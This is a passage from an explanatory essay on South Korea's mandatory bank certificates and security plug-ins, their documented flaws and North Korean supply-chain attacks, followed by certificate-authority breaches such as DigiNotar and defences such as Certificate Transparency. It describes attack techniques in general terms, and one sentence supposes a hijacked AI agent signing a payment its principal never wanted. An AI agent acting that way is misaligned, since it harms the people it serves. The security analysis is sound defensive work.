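*Too Much of a Good Thing* (Yun, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the Korean university KAIST, measured how common these programs are. In a survey of 400 people, 97% of those who used online banking had installed them, and 59% of participants did not understand what the programs were for. The researchers inspected the computers of 48 users and found an average of nine programs on each, many of them versions from 2022 or earlier. Of 17 large banks in the study, 13 still declared the programs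 mandatory.

No law gives these programs the status the certificate once had, yet banks still use them, which supports Park's emphasis on institutions and habits. A bank that drops them saves its customers some trouble, but it may have to explain itself after the next fraud and can no longer say that it took the usual precautions.

In September 2025, after break-ins at telecommunications and financial companies, the president's National Security Office promised to restrict the software that banks and public bodies force people to install. The Asia Business Daily quoted the office as wanting to improve Korea's "Galapagos" security environment, meaning one that had evolved in isolation. The government published its plan on 22 October. According to a summary by the law firm Shin & Kim (2025), *범부처 정보보호 종합대책 수립*, the plan would limit the installation of security software in stages and rely more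 on multi-factor authentication and on AI systems that detect unusual activity. Lee (2025) reports in *South Korea launches major cybersecurity overhaul after wave of hacking incidents* that a fuller national strategy was due by the end of that year.

Exactly a year after the phase-out plan came out, nine of the country's 19 banks still required customers to install separate security programs, according to figures that the legislator Son Myeong-su presented at a parliamentary audit on 22 October 2026. The head of the Financial Supervisory Service, Lee Chan-jin, replied that he would discuss improvements with the ministries and the Financial Services Commission, according to 임 (2026), in *은행 보안 프로그램이 해킹 통로*, a report by the news site iNews24. His answer suggests that no binding rule yet required banks to stop. Nine of 19 is a lower share than the 13 of 17 in the KAIST study, but the two counts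 cover different groups of banks and may define a requirement differently, so they are weak evidence of a decline.

### One certificate becomes several

The old certificate is still issued under a new name, the joint certificate. Its issuers also offer a "financial certificate" that they store in the cloud, so customers no longer have to manage a certificate folder. Competitors include certificates from individual banks and from Kakao, Naver, Toss and PASS. In *양자내성암호 시대, 대한민국 인증서 경쟁력 주목해야*, a column for ZDNet Korea, the security specialist 최운호 (2026) writes that one person may hold as many as four or five certificates.

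More companies now issue certificates. KISA's *본인확인기관 정기적합성심사 설명회* (2026), a briefing on the regular inspection of companies that may verify people's identities, lists 13 that do so with certificates. Seven are banks, one is the company behind Toss, and the other five are former accredited authorities, which lost their privileges in 2020 but are still in business. KISA has also announced a project to prepare the joint certificate for cryptography that quantum computers could not break, so it evidently expects people to keep using the certificate for years.

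Koreans now have several certificates again, as many bank customers did before the accredited one, but this time many services accept certificates from competing issuers. Customers can therefore leave one issuer without losing access to everything else. Part of the burden falls on the services, which have to connect to each issuer they accept. Seungjoo Kim, a security professor who also worked on the KAIST study, warned in 2020 that early leaders such as Kakao or the mobile carriers might monopolise the new market.

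## Did the mandatory certificate and its software make banking safer?

The certificate probably prevented some thefts, but nobody has measured how many. There is better evidence on the security software that banks made customers install with it, and most of it is unfavourable. Researchers found serious flaws in these programs, and North Korean hackers used some of them to get into South Korean companies and public bodies.

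On paper, Korean banks were stricter than the two British banks and the American bank that Kim and colleagues examined:

| | Korean banks | British bank A | British bank B | American bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How customers prove who they are | password, one-time code or card, private key in a file | password, one-time code | password, secret key in a hardware device | password, one-time code |
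| Signed payments | yes | no | yes | no |
| Encryption | special plug-in | browser | browser | browser |
| Antivirus and firewall | required | optional | optional | optional |
| Keystroke encryption | required | optional | none | none |

A thief robbing a Korean customer had to get past every check that British bank A used, and also obtain a signature. Kim and colleagues still conclude that the Korean software offered "at best a modest improvement". They compared security features, not losses, so their conclusion depends on their arguments about how thieves could get around each feature.

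### How thieves got the key

A signature protects a customer only if nobody else can use her private key. The safest place for the key is a hardware token, such as a smart card, which computes signatures internally and never releases the key. In a 2008 government survey cited by Kim and colleagues, only 1.8% of 849 respondents used one. The rest kept the key as a file on a hard disk or a USB stick, where malware could copy it.

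The thief then needed the password for the file. Banks locked an account after five wrong entries, but a thief with a copy of the file could guess as many times as he liked on his own computer. At a million guesses a second, he could try every password of eight lower-case letters in less than two and a half days. Only 56% of the people in the 2008 survey mixed letters, numbers and special characters in their passwords. About 63% used a password that was the same as or similar to one they used elsewhere, which made it easier to guess for a thief who knew their other passwords.

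Thieves often didn't have to guess the password, because they could capture it with a keylogger, a program that records what people type. Kim and colleagues describe two Chinese hackers who used keyloggers to steal 450 million won (about 386,000 US dollars) from 86 accounts at 32 financial services. The hackers used the captured passwords to get the victims' private keys, so the signatures did not stop them. Presumably they also got past the security cards or one-time codes, so the certificate was not the only check that failed. We can't tell from this case how many other thieves gave up because they could not get a key.

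According to Yun and colleagues, the first known hacking theft from a Korean internet bank was discovered in 2005, and the thief had used a keylogger to learn a certificate's password. The regulator responded in 2006 by revising its rules to require keylogger protection and other security programs. But in 2008, 98% of the people in the government survey still kept their keys in ordinary files.

### When malware controls the screen

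Malware can also misuse a key without copying it. Suppose a customer with an infected computer wants to send 500,000 won to her landlord. She types the landlord's account number, and the malware replaces it with a thief's while her screen still shows the landlord's. She enters her password, the plug-in signs the altered payment with her key, and the bank receives a valid signature.

A hardware token does not prevent this if it signs whatever the computer sends it. Kim and colleagues argue that the token needs its own display, where the customer can read what she is signing, and its own keypad, so that malware cannot capture her PIN. Most tokens in Korean internet banking lacked these features. A hijacked AI agent would create a similar problem, because it could validly sign a payment that its principal never wanted.

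Kim and colleagues conclude that digital signatures are not an appropriate response where malware is the main threat. This is a little unfair to the Korean system, because an ordinary one-time code, like those at British bank A and the American bank, does not depend on the payee either, so the same malware could redirect those customers' payments. Korean customers were no worse off against this malware, and they were better protected against a thief who had only their login details and codes. A text message that states the payee and the amount protects better against such malware, since a program on the computer cannot change what the customer's phone displays.

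A digital signature does not protect a customer when a criminal persuades her by telephone to make the payment herself, because the bank receives exactly what she signed. In August 2025, Korea's Financial Services Commission proposed requiring financial companies and others responsible for preventing these scams to compensate victims for some or all of their losses (*FSC Introduces Measures to Strengthen Anti-vishing Capabilities in Financial Sector*, 2025). This would give banks a stronger reason to find out which protections work.

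### What the extra programs added

The antivirus program, firewall and keystroke encryption were supposed to keep malware away from the customer's key and password. Kim and colleagues accept that these programs may have worked against simple malware, but doubt that they could stop professional criminals. Leading antivirus products caught only 5% to 46% of new malware in its first days. The firewall ran only while the customer was banking, so malware could record her details and send them out after she logged off. Keystroke encryption works only if it intercepts what she types before the malware does, and its makers could not guarantee it would.

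The Korean system also prevented bank customers from using some protections that browsers provided elsewhere. Google's Chrome, for example, ran each tab as a separate process to limit the damage a malicious page could do, but Koreans could not use it for banking. Korean banks set up encrypted connections with unpublished protocols, whereas researchers had studied and tested the standard web protocol for years.

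Kim and colleagues also cite a security company's estimate that 31.1% of the world's malware came from South Korea in 2010. This suggests many Korean computers were infected despite the compulsory antivirus software. The estimate is poor evidence about bank theft, though, because criminals may use infected computers to send spam or attack websites instead, and South Korea's widespread fast broadband would attract them anyway.

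In January 2010, Kim and colleagues surveyed 401 volunteers about the system. Eighty had banked online both in Korea and abroad. Of these, 56 preferred the foreign services, mostly because they were simpler or more compatible with web standards. None of the 56 gave security as the main reason. Of the 24 who preferred the Korean services, 14 said they felt more secure. The researchers suggest that people may assume a service that is hard to use is also secure.

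The researchers invited people interested in Korean online banking, which probably attracted people with complaints. When reviewers asked how representative the sample was, the researchers surveyed another 261 users and got similar answers about usability. But the people who could compare Korean and foreign banks were younger and better educated than most customers, and two-thirds were aged 25 to 34. The survey is good evidence that young people with experience abroad found the Korean system annoying, but it does not show whether they were more or less likely to lose money.

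### Nineteen flaws in seven programs

The KAIST-led study of 2025 also tested seven of the background programs that major banks required. Yun and colleagues sent the programs requests from web pages, took apart their code, and fed some of them malformed data to see whether they would crash. They found 19 vulnerabilities. They did not name the products because a government agency asked them not to.

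Yun and colleagues trace the problems to four design faults, beginning with too much trust in web pages. Browser makers assume that any page may be hostile, but the Korean programs accept commands from pages because the bank's page has to turn keyboard protection on and off. In two of the programs, a hostile page could use the same commands to turn off the protection or capture what the customer typed, even in other applications.

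The programs also weakened the customer's encrypted connections to other websites. Each vendor's installer added the vendor's own root CA to the computer's list of trusted authorities so that the browser could set up an encrypted link with the program. Because the installer added the root directly, the vendor did not have to meet any browser maker's conditions. Anyone who obtained the root's private key could issue a certificate for any website, and the affected computers would accept it.

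One vendor had shipped that private key, in encrypted form, inside the program that customers downloaded. Yun and colleagues recovered it and used it to sign a certificate for google.com. A criminal who did the same and could intercept a customer's connection, for instance on public Wi-Fi, could have posed as Google or the customer's bank. Uninstalling the program left the root in place, as happened with five of the seven programs, so everyone who had ever installed it remained exposed. By then the root was no longer needed, because major browsers had stopped requiring encryption for connections within one computer.

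Another weakness was that the programs ran outside the browser. A browser confines each page's code to a sandbox, a closed-off area from which it cannot reach the rest of the computer. An attacker who takes over the part of the browser that displays a page must still escape the sandbox, which is difficult. Yun and colleagues cite earlier research that counted 196 exploits in 2022 that took over this part of the browser and only five that escaped the sandbox. The Korean programs are already outside the sandbox and accept requests from inside it. The researchers found that a malicious page could use one of them to install and run software on the customer's computer. In two others, memory-handling errors let an attacker disable the security features.

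The last fault concerns privacy. To help banks spot unusual logins, some of the programs collect network addresses, hardware serial numbers and system settings. The researchers found a way for outsiders to read data that one program had encrypted for its vendor. Three certificate programs revealed the customer's legal name to web pages, even in private browsing mode. Yet criminals could avoid detection fairly easily, because the program that checks for a suspicious computer runs on their own machines, where they can alter its report before it goes to the bank.

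The certificate was also at risk. One program gave the page a copy of the customer's encrypted private key even if she entered the wrong password. An attacker who also exploited the keystroke flaw could have obtained both the key and the password and used them to get into her bank account.

The study shows that the programs exposed almost every online banking customer to attacks that an ordinary browser would have stopped. It does not prove that anyone lost money through these flaws. It also did not test whether the programs blocked any real malware, so it does not show whether customers were safer on balance.

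Few customers could judge the risk. Only 15% of survey participants knew that the programs run all the time, and none identified the function that collects data about the computer. Even so, 44% chose one of the two most favourable answers when asked how much the programs helped.

Yun and colleagues cite over 207 million registered users in 2022, about four times South Korea's population. The figure, from the Bank of Korea, counts internet banking registrations, so someone registered with four banks counts four times. It doesn't measure how many people have the software, let alone how many computers have it.

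The check of 48 computers found an average of nine programs, but this may not hold for the whole country. The researchers recruited participants through their university and social networks, and 44 of the 48 were in their twenties. The number of programs ranged from none for two people to 24 for one. The age of the software is more worrying, because 27 of the 48 had versions from 2022 or earlier, which lacked later security fixes.

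### Why the repairs stalled

In early 2024 the researchers met two government agencies and an industry association, and the agencies then passed detailed reports to the vendors. Everyone agreed to keep the findings secret until May 2025. The paper's summary states that vendors have patched all 19 vulnerabilities. According to its detailed account, however, vendors fixed what they could fix immediately, and in many other cases they left the faulty function in place and only restricted which websites could reach it.

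Flaws in these programs are hard to fix partly because each program works together with code on the bank's website. To remove the keystroke flaw, for example, a vendor would have to drop an outdated form of encryption from its program. Customers of any bank whose website still used that encryption could then no longer log in properly. The vendor would have to persuade every client to change a working website at the same time, and many were reluctant.

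Customers also get the programs from banks and public bodies, not directly from the vendors. Yun and colleagues compared the copies of one program that nine institutions were distributing. The oldest was from February 2019 and the newest from August 2023. A customer installing the program for the first time could therefore get a version that was already years out of date.

When researchers demonstrated an attack from a test address, one vendor first responded by blocking that address, although a real attacker would have used a different one. It fixed the problem properly after a second report. Vendors with poor products were in little danger of losing customers, because banks had their own reasons for keeping the software, including the fear of blame after a fraud.

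The design faults were still unresolved when KAIST announced the results in June 2025, according to the Asia Business Daily's *KAIST*. Professor Yongdae Kim, who co-led the study, called for banks to stop requiring non-standard software and follow web standards instead.

### Hackers came in through the software

The researchers began their study because attackers had already used such programs. In 2020, the North Korean group Lazarus targeted users of VeraPort, a program common on Korean banking and government websites. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of South Korean supply chains using stolen security certificates* (2020), the group compromised sites that supported VeraPort and used stolen security certificates to install malware on visitors' computers.

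A larger campaign began in April 2021, when Lazarus hacked Initech, a Korean company that makes security software for online banking, and looked for weaknesses in its product. From June 2022 the group used what it had found, placing malicious code on the websites of Korean news organisations. Visitors with a vulnerable version of Initech's program downloaded malware just by opening one of these sites, without visiting their bank's website. Daum News' *NK's Lazarus Group hacked 61 S. Korean media, organizations* (2023) reports that the police found 207 infected computers in 61 organisations.

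The police estimated that 10 million computers had the software. Yun and colleagues misread this figure when they write that these attacks compromised over 10 million computers. The computers with the software were at risk until their owners updated it, and about 80% had done so by mid-April 2023. The police believed that Lazarus had been preparing a much larger attack, and said that they had stopped it.

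The 61 organisations included eight media companies, three defence-related organisations, three national public institutions and 43 private companies. The police found no stolen money or leaked data, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Police Identify Lazarus Group Behind Inisafe Hacking... No Additional Financial Damage Reported*, so the attack is not evidence of bank fraud. It does show that an employee who installed the software to pay a bill gave hackers a way into her employer's network, a harm that would not appear in a bank's own accounts.

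A similar attack exploited MagicLine, a program for logging in with the joint certificate, and by June 2023 had infected computers at more than 50 public institutions and companies. The developer had released a patch in March, but few people had installed it. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Famous Domestic 'Gongdong Injeungseo Login' Program Breached*, South Korea's intelligence service warned that the program starts automatically until the user updates or deletes it. Someone who last used a certificate years ago may therefore still be running the vulnerable version.

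South Korea's National Intelligence Service and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described one of the MagicLine attacks in a joint advisory, *DPRK state-linked cyber actors conduct software supply chain attacks* (2023). The hackers used MagicLine to enter an internet-connected computer. From there they exploited a second product, which linked the organisation's outward-facing and internal networks, to reach an internal computer. That product's security rules blocked the malware from sending out the data it had found.

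Such attacks continued after the warnings of 2023. The Hacker News' *Lazarus Hits 6 South Korean Firms via Cross EX, Innorix Flaws* (2025) reports that, from November 2024, the same group attacked at least six Korean organisations through flaws in other Korean software.

These campaigns illustrate the danger of a monoculture. Lazarus could spend a year studying one program because it knew millions of Koreans had it, including people in defence companies and ministries. Popular foreign software attracts attackers for the same reason, and the joint advisory also describes an attack through 3CX, a communications product with customers in many countries. People who distrust an ordinary product can usually choose another, but many Koreans had to install their bank's program or go without online banking.

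### The stolen officials' certificates

Korean civil servants have their own certificate system, the government public key infrastructure (GPKI), which they use to sign documents and log in to internal systems. GPKI is separate from the system for bank customers, but it had a similar weakness because officials kept their private keys in password-protected files that someone else could copy.

In August 2025 two hackers published data from the computer of another hacker, who was spying on South Korea and Taiwan. *APT Down* (Saber and cyb0rg, 2025), an article in the magazine *Phrack*, reports that the computer contained thousands of GPKI certificate and key files and a program for guessing their passwords. The spy had also tried some of the recovered passwords on accounts at the Ministry of Unification.

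The interior ministry confirmed an intrusion that October. It said that 650 officials were affected and that only three of the certificates were still valid when it cancelled them on 13 August, according to the Lokmat Times' *South Korea tightens security measures after detecting signs of hacking* (2025). The hackers' figure of thousands of files could be consistent with this. The file names suggest that an official could have separate keys for signing and encryption, so there may have been several files for each person.

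The ministry's reply understates how serious the theft was. The intruders had access to Onnara, the online system civil servants use to exchange documents, from September 2022 to July 2025. The Korea Herald's *E-government holes* (2025) explains that they entered through the government's remote-access network using GPKI certificates. A certificate that had expired by August 2025 may well have been valid when they used it. Expiry limited how long each stolen certificate was useful, but the intruders still had access for almost three years. The system also recorded many failed logins without raising an alarm.

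The ministry blamed the leak on careless users and told government bodies to stop officials from sharing certificates. Its other measures suggest it no longer considered a certificate and password sufficient. On 4 August it began requiring telephone confirmation for remote access, and it plans to replace the certificates with biometric logins, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of the Interior and Safety*.

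The spy's identity is still unclear. Saber and cyb0rg attribute the spying to the North Korean group Kimsuky, but they also think the spy was probably Chinese and worked for both countries. They consider it possible that someone planted the clues pointing to Kimsuky. The Diplomat's *China Hacked South Korea's Government But Was It Really North Korea* (2025) raises the same question. The spy's identity makes little difference to the security of the certificates, because anyone who copied the files and guessed the passwords could have used them.

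### One certificate for every site

Most of these problems come from poor storage or bad software, which the authorities could in principle have fixed. In the Standards University article, Keechang Kim objects to the certificate itself, because it "can open all the doors" to the sites where its owner has registered.

FIDO, his preferred alternative, avoids this by using a separate pair of keys for each website. When a customer registers, her phone or security key creates a new pair, keeps the private key and gives the site the public one. At each login, the site sends new data for the device to sign. Her browser identifies the site to the device, which uses only the key that belongs to that site.

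Suppose a criminal copies the bank.example website to bank-login.example and sends a customer the link. Even if she believes the page is genuine and tries to log in, her device has no key for the false address, so it signs nothing the criminal can use. The criminal also cannot collect the fingerprint or PIN that unlocks her device, because it never goes to the website. Each site gets a different key, so sites cannot use the keys to track her, whereas the Korean certificate contained its holder's name and a serial number.

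Kim is right about the damage a stolen certificate could do, but his comparison leaves out two problems. If a bank let people replace a lost FIDO key online by entering personal details, as they could with the Korean certificate, thieves would phish for those details instead. FIDO also does not stop malware on the customer's computer, which can change the payee after she logs in unless a separate device shows her the payment.

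A site-bound key also cannot establish a customer's legal name, as the accredited certificate did. It shows the bank only that the person who registered earlier is back. With FIDO alone, a broker would have to check a new customer's passport or find someone else to vouch for her identity.

Kim seems to go too far in arguing that nobody can combine the two designs without losing the essential features of each. A bank could ask for the certificate once, when a customer opens an account, and have her register a site-bound key for everyday logins. Because she would rarely use the certificate, criminals would have fewer chances to steal it. They could still open new accounts in her name with a stolen certificate, so the issuer would have to be strict about who received one. Yun and colleagues also recommend WebAuthn, the web standard for site-bound keys, partly because it works in modern browsers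 without special software.

### The missing fraud figures

No study has compared fraud at Korean banks with and without the mandate. In 2011 Kim and colleagues urged the Korean government to publish reliable statistics on electronic crime. They noted that few countries had full figures on bank fraud. In Europe, only Britain, France, Spain and the Netherlands published them. Without reliable Korean figures, researchers could not tell whether Korean customers lost more or less per transfer than British ones.

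A comparison of banking safety before and after the certificate requirement ended in 2015 would be hard to interpret, because many institutions kept the certificate and the software anyway, customers were moving to phones, and criminals were changing their methods. A better test would compare, over the same years, banks that dropped the software with banks that kept it, and count both thefts from customers and infections that came through the software.

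Until someone does this, the case for the signature is reasonable but unproven. The signature protected payments from alteration after the customer had signed them, but it also gave thieves another credential to steal. The case for the compulsory programs is much weaker, because attacks through them are well documented and nobody has shown that they prevented more harm than they caused.

The bank break-ins of 2026 do not show whether the certificate and its software made banking safer, because the attackers did not go through customers' computers. Seven Korean financial companies reported leaks of personal data that autumn, and the attackers may have used AI tools to find weak points. The Korea Herald's *False security* (2026) reports that they apparently targeted outward-facing systems, such as services for loan agents and employees, rather than the core networks that handle deposits and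 transfers. *Banks ramp up cybersecurity budgets for 2027 following hacking spree* (Lee, 2026) reports that the leaks affected about 25,000 customers at Shinhan Bank, 2,210 at KB Kookmin and 89 at Hana. Woori Bank and NH Nonghyup Bank blocked similar attempts. Their defences reportedly included biometric checks, limits on which network addresses could connect, and stricter separation between networks.

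## What happens when a certificate authority is compromised?

Korean thieves had to steal customers' keys one at a time. An intruder inside a certificate authority (CA) can use it to certify a key the intruder made, without stealing any site's key. On the web, almost any CA in a browser's root store can issue a certificate for almost any site.

Suppose bank.example buys its certificate from a careful CA, and an intruder gets a careless CA to sign a second certificate for the same name. Browsers accept both, so the bank cannot protect its customers by choosing a good issuer. The bank can publish a list of the CAs that may certify its name. CAs have to check this list before issuing a certificate, but an intruder who controls a CA can skip the check. The security of every site therefore depends on the worst-run CA. *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011), by the Dutch digital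 rights group Bits of Freedom, put the number of companies issuing certificates in the hundreds.

The attacker must also route the victim's traffic to a machine that holds the matching private key. One way is to corrupt the domain name system (DNS), which translates site names into network addresses. A criminal might manage this on a café's Wi-Fi, or a government across a whole country.

### The break-in at DigiNotar

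DigiNotar began in 1998 as a collaboration of Dutch notaries. It sold website certificates, certificates for signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones, and certificates for government services under a state programme called PKIoverheid. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) at the security company Fox-IT examined 265 of DigiNotar's machines and reconstructed the break-in for the Dutch interior ministry in *Black Tulip*.

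The intruder entered DigiNotar's outer web servers on 17 June 2011. The CA servers were in a separate part of the network with no direct connection to the internet, but the firewall allowed many exceptions. The intruder relayed a connection through machines they already controlled, reached the CA servers on 1 July, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July.

DigiNotar kept its private keys in a hardware module. Staff activated a key with a smartcard, and while the key was active, anyone who controlled the CA software could use it to sign certificates. Korean bank tokens without a display had a similar weakness. DigiNotar could not say when staff had activated most of the keys, but some servers had been signing revocation lists automatically, which required an active key.

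The investigators found that the intruder had controlled all eight CA servers, including the one for government certificates. They identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out others, because the servers stored their own logs and someone had tampered with those logs. Some serial numbers on the servers matched nothing in DigiNotar's records, and DigiNotar could not revoke certificates it did not know about.

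DigiNotar had passed its audits, the latest in March 2011. Yet Fox-IT's early findings included easily guessed passwords, unpatched software and missing antivirus protection, according to SC Magazine's *DigiNotar breach fallout widens as more details emerge*. *De zaak 'DigiNotar'* (Dirkx, 2012), a review by the Dutch government's audit service, found that supervisors relied heavily on the auditor and paid little attention to how thorough its audits were; auditors never made unannounced visits.

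### Six weeks of silence

DigiNotar discovered the false certificates on 19 July, after staff repaired a routine check that compared issued certificates with office records. It hired a security firm and, over the next eight days, revoked the false certificates it had found. It did not tell the browser makers or the government, although its PKIoverheid contract required it to report serious incidents. It missed a certificate for *.google.com, which covered Gmail and many other Google services.

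Someone used that certificate against people in Iran, mostly between 4 and 29 August. Hoogstraaten and colleagues think the attacker probably planted false entries in DNS servers, so that people who typed Google's address reached the attacker's machine. The attacker could then read their traffic or collect their passwords.

Many of the victims' browsers checked with DigiNotar's server whether the Google certificate was still valid. DigiNotar had not revoked it, so the check did not protect the victims, but the server recorded the network addresses the requests came from. There were 298,140 addresses, 95% of them in Iran. This count is only a rough guide to the number of victims, because several people may share an address and some old browsers never made the check.

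Chrome exposed the attack because Google had built in a list of the CAs its own sites used. In late August, a Gmail user in Iran posted Chrome's warning on a Google forum, and DigiNotar revoked the certificate on 29 August. *Analysis of ‘Operation Black Tulip’*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, mentions reports of two months of eavesdropping. That is too long, because the first false certificate was only seven weeks old on 29 August.

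DigiNotar's American owner, Vasco, expected the effect on its website certificate business to be "minimal", according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

### The Dutch government's dilemma

Browser makers began removing DigiNotar within days. At first Mozilla, which makes Firefox, exempted the Dutch state's certificates at the government's request, because the government's security team believed the intruder had not reached them. On 2 September Fox-IT reported that it could not rule out that the intruder had reached them. Mozilla then withdrew the exemption, as it explained in *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011).

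According to Dirkx, the government did not know how many of DigiNotar's certificates each public body held or what they were for. Some protected websites. Others let computers at different organisations exchange data with no person present, so nobody could click past a warning if a certificate stopped working. Officials feared trouble with tax filing, court documents, police systems and DigiD, the login that Dutch citizens use for public services.

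Ministers withdrew their trust in DigiNotar that night and took over its operations. According to *Evaluatie van de rijkscrisisorganisatie tijdens de DigiNotar-crisis*, a report by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie), they did so because they needed someone to manage the company's certificates while customers moved to other issuers. They also hoped to keep browser makers from rejecting every certificate under the Dutch state's root, including those from issuers that had not been breached.

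Microsoft planned to release an update on Tuesday 6 September that would block DigiNotar's certificates on Windows computers. The public would lose confidence in the government if officials called the certificates safe and Microsoft then blocked them, but calling them unsafe might itself disrupt public services. Officials asked Microsoft for more time to keep those services running, and Microsoft made the update optional in the Netherlands for a week. Dutch users who did not install it during that week remained exposed to the false certificates.

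The government declared DigiD safe again on 6 September. It sent seven teams to help municipalities replace their certificates. Lawyers alone had about 13,000 certificates to replace. The Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie judged the response effective. Dirkx agrees but attributes some of the success to luck, because the bad news came on a Friday and officials could use the weekend to respond.

### Why Comodo survived

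Five months earlier, an intruder had obtained false certificates from Comodo, a much larger CA. Comodo let partner companies check applicants on its behalf, and on 15 March 2011 the intruder used one partner's account to order nine certificates for Google, Yahoo, Skype and others. Comodo (2011) reported that it revoked all nine as soon as it discovered them and alerted the browser makers. It knew of only one that the intruder had definitely received. Fox-IT later found a script on a DigiNotar server containing the same signature that investigators had found after the Comodo attack.

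Mozilla blocked the nine certificates in Firefox and left Comodo in its root store. It gave three reasons for treating DigiNotar differently: DigiNotar had not told Mozilla about the break-in, nobody knew how many false certificates existed, and someone was using them against real people.

Peter Gutmann, a security researcher in New Zealand, suspected that size mattered more, and that Comodo had escaped removal because it was too big to fail. In 2015 he pointed out that Mozilla had checked how widely another CA was used before removing it. That CA accounted for about one in a million of Firefox's certificate checks. Laurie (2015), in *TB2F CAs as (un)official browser policy*, replied that Comodo had lost control of one account, knew exactly which certificates it had issued, and had not hidden the facts for six weeks. He added that removing DigiNotar had caused considerable trouble, particularly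 for the Dutch.

Laurie's reply is enough to justify different treatment, but Gutmann had a point about size. Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011) acknowledges that removing trust in Comodo risked breaking a significant part of the web. Comodo had also signed the false certificates directly with a root key. If it had used a separate intermediate CA for each partner, Mozilla could have blocked the compromised partner's intermediate without affecting Comodo's other customers.

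Some people objected to browser makers having this power at all. One reader of Mozilla's DigiNotar announcement complained that Mozilla was acting as judge, jury and executioner, and that innocent site owners would suffer. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla answered that no CA has a right to be included in Firefox, and that keeping DigiNotar would endanger many more people than removing it. His answer is convincing for DigiNotar, since nobody could separate its good certificates from its false ones, but less reassuring for site owners, who have no say in the decision and little time to prepare.

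### Removing a giant slowly

Symantec is a better test of whether a CA can be too large to remove, because it was large and had behaved badly. In 2015 it issued about 2,600 certificates that nobody had requested, including some for Google's own sites (arkadiyt, 2018, *Quantifying Untrusted Symantec Certificates*). A second case began in January 2017 with certificates from Crosscert (Böck, 2017, *Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates*). Crosscert was a Korean partner of Symantec and one of the six authorities that issued South Korea's accredited certificates.

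Google found that Symantec had let at least four outside parties issue certificates without proper supervision. It said at least 30,000 certificates were affected. Symantec rejected that figure, saying it had identified only 127 wrongly issued certificates and that they had harmed no consumers. The companies were probably counting different things, since a certificate can be accurate even if nobody checked it properly.

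In January 2015, Symantec had issued more than 30% of the web's valid certificates. Google argued that removing Symantec suddenly would flood users with warnings and teach them to ignore warnings. If only one browser acted, people would blame the browser. Google first proposed to accept Symantec's certificates for shorter and shorter periods. *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (Google, 2017) set out the final plan, under which Chrome would reject the older certificates from April 2018 and nearly all the rest from October 2018. Symantec meanwhile arranged to sell its certificate business to DigiCert.

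Browser makers removed DigiNotar within days, but took 21 months from the first public report to remove Symantec. One reason is that nobody had caught attackers using Symantec's certificates. Symantec was probably also too big to remove quickly. If someone had broken into it as thoroughly as into DigiNotar, browser makers would have had to choose between exposing their users and breaking a large part of the web.

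### Making every certificate public

Google might have learned of the DigiNotar certificate in July if it had been able to see every certificate issued in its name. Certificate Transparency, which Laurie helped design at Google after the attacks of 2011, provides such a record. It works roughly like this:

1. Before issuing a certificate for bank.example, the CA sends a near-final version to several public logs.
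2. Each log returns a signed receipt with the time, which is a promise to publish the entry soon, traditionally within 24 hours.
3. The CA puts the receipts into the certificate.
4. The browser rejects the certificate unless it comes with enough receipts from logs that the browser maker recognises. Chrome has required this of all newly issued public certificates since 2018.
5. The bank, or a monitoring service it uses, searches new entries for its name. If it finds a certificate it did not order, it asks the CA to revoke it and alerts the browser makers.

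An intruder in a CA must then either publish the false certificate, where the bank can find it, or use one that browsers reject.

The logs also need a safeguard against operators who delete or alter entries. Each log's software computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of every entry. It then combines the fingerprints in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one fingerprint remains. The operator signs and publishes this last fingerprint, which would change if any old entry were changed. To prove that a certificate is in a log of a billion entries, the operator needs to supply only about 30 fingerprints, because halving a billion 30 times leaves about one. An operator could still show different versions of the log to different people, who would discover this only by comparing what they received.

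After the 2015 incident, Google required Symantec to log all its certificates. Andrew Ayer, the researcher who reported the 2017 cases, found them in the public logs. Logging therefore helped catch a careless CA, although it did not make Symantec more careful.

Public logs help expose wrongly issued certificates only if someone checks them, as a 2025 case shows. Fina, a Croatian CA, issued 12 certificates that Cloudflare had not requested for 1.1.1.1, the address of the American company's public DNS service. The first dated from February 2024, and the certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, when other people drew attention to them. It admitted that its monitoring had not covered certificates for numerical addresses and that its alerts were too poorly filtered to be useful. Fina said that it had issued the certificates by mistake during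 internal tests and had destroyed the private keys. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

Chrome, Firefox and Safari did not trust Fina, but Microsoft did, so software that used the Windows root store could have accepted the certificates. Cloudflare missed them for a year and a half despite its expertise, so a small bank or shop could easily miss such certificates too.

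### Why revocation often fails

Once the bank finds a false certificate, the CA can revoke it, but browsers may continue to accept it. Most browsers that check a certificate with the CA's server accept the certificate if the server doesn't respond, because users would otherwise lose access to legitimate sites whenever the server failed. A false certificate is useful to an attacker who controls the victim's connection, and that attacker can also block the browser's request to the CA, so the check tends to fail in these attacks.

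After the Comodo attack, Mozilla considered telling users to make Firefox reject any certificate whose revocation status it couldn't check, but feared that this too would break much of the web. Instead, it added a list of the false certificates' serial numbers to Firefox so that the browser would reject them. It kept the attack secret until the update was ready, six days after hearing from Comodo, and later said the secrecy was a mistake. Browsers now routinely use such lists. Chrome downloads a short list of important revocations, and Firefox downloads a compressed list meant to cover nearly all revocations. An attacker cannot defeat these lists by blocking a single revocation check.

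A list of revoked serial numbers does not help with certificates that nobody knows about. On 1 September 2011, at Fox-IT's suggestion, DigiNotar changed its server to reject every certificate missing from the company's own records, instead of only those listed as revoked. Even this could fail, because the CA software may have been able to produce a false certificate with the same serial number as a real one.

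The CA also learns from online checks which sites people visit. Investigators used DigiNotar's records to help count the Iranian victims, but a CA could collect the same information about anyone. The CA/Browser Forum cites privacy as one reason to rely less on revocation services.

### Shorter lifetimes

The Forum's other answer is its 2025 ballot, which cuts the maximum certificate lifetime in stages to 47 days. According to Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*, the limit falls from 200 days to 100 on 15 March 2027. The Forum's first limit was 60 months.

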